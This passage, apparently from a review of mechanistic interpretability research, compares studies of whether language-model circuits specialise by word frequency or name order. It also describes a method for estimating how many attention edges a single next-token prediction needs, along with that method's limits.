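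The researchers then ran the same circuit search on these six models. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect specialisation when the differences are this large.

However, this was an easy case because the two rules relied on different kinds of component. It doesn't show that the tests would detect one head receiving different signals. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't look for specialisation between features inside a component or between token positions. Their main test could also miss differences in accuracy smaller than about one to three percentage points.

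Edges from one condition helped slightly more in that condition than elsewhere, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. The advantage disappeared with zero ablation, but accuracy in the three largest models also fell almost to chance, which left little room to detect a difference.

A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Between 94% and 99% of the benefit transferred between frequency bands. Only one of the five models had a statistically reliable advantage on its own band, a difference of 1.9 points. Circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger in this task.

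### Two kinds of variation

These findings are compatible with those of Franco and colleagues because the studies varied different things. A model may need different cues to find the first and second names in a pair, but it can copy a rare word in the same way as a common one. We should therefore expect name order to affect the computation more than word frequency does.

The studies also defined edges differently. If one head sends another the signal "second item in a pair" in one sentence and "repeated word" in the next, Bayat Makou and colleagues would draw the same edge for both sentences, while Franco and colleagues would draw two different ones. A graph of components therefore may not show a difference between signals.

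But the groups that Franco and colleagues found don't prove that the model uses different mechanisms, because word frequency also caused small, consistent differences between circuits that had little effect on what the circuits could do. A better test would be to insert the "second item in a pair" signal into a sentence where the first name is correct. If the Name Mover uses the signal as described, it should attend more to the wrong name.

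### How much of the network one prediction needs

Inputs can also differ in how much of the network they need. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, measured this in ten language models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, using thousands of short passages from Wikipedia. In their detailed graph, each transfer of information by a head from one token to another is a separate edge. For a text of 100 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about five million edges.

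One method finds a small subgraph for a single prediction by starting at the last position in the final layer and working backwards. It scores each edge by the size of the vector it carries, as a share of the total size of the vectors entering the same node. If three edges entering a node carry vectors of size 6, 3 and 1, they score 60%, 30% and 10%. The method repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge available, then runs the model with all the other edges set to zero.

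About 0.1% of the edges, or 5,000 in this example, were enough to recover the model's most likely next token. With 1% of the edges, the subgraph recovered 40–60% of the model's probability distribution. Recovering more of it required many more edges, especially from attention heads in later layers. A circuit that recovers the model's top token can therefore leave out most of the computation behind the full prediction.

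The number of edges needed also varied between inputs. Inputs that needed more edges in one of the ten models tended to need more in the others, with an average correlation of 0.52 between pairs of models. Predictions tended to need more edges when the model was uncertain, although this correlation averaged only 0.22, and when the most likely next word was rare. This fits another finding by Bayat Makou and colleagues, that models reach their final answer in later layers when copying rare words. Rare words may therefore require more computation without requiring a different mechanism.

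The components in the 0.1% subgraphs for two random passages overlapped by about 50%, far more than expected by chance. But the passages had no task in common, so the shared components probably do general processing used in most predictions, like the MLP blocks in Li and Subramani's circuits.

The method may also overestimate how many edges a prediction needs. A large vector can have little effect on the answer, and two large vectors can cancel out, so a vector's size is only a rough guide to its importance. Kervadec and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on the size of the smallest subgraph that would work.
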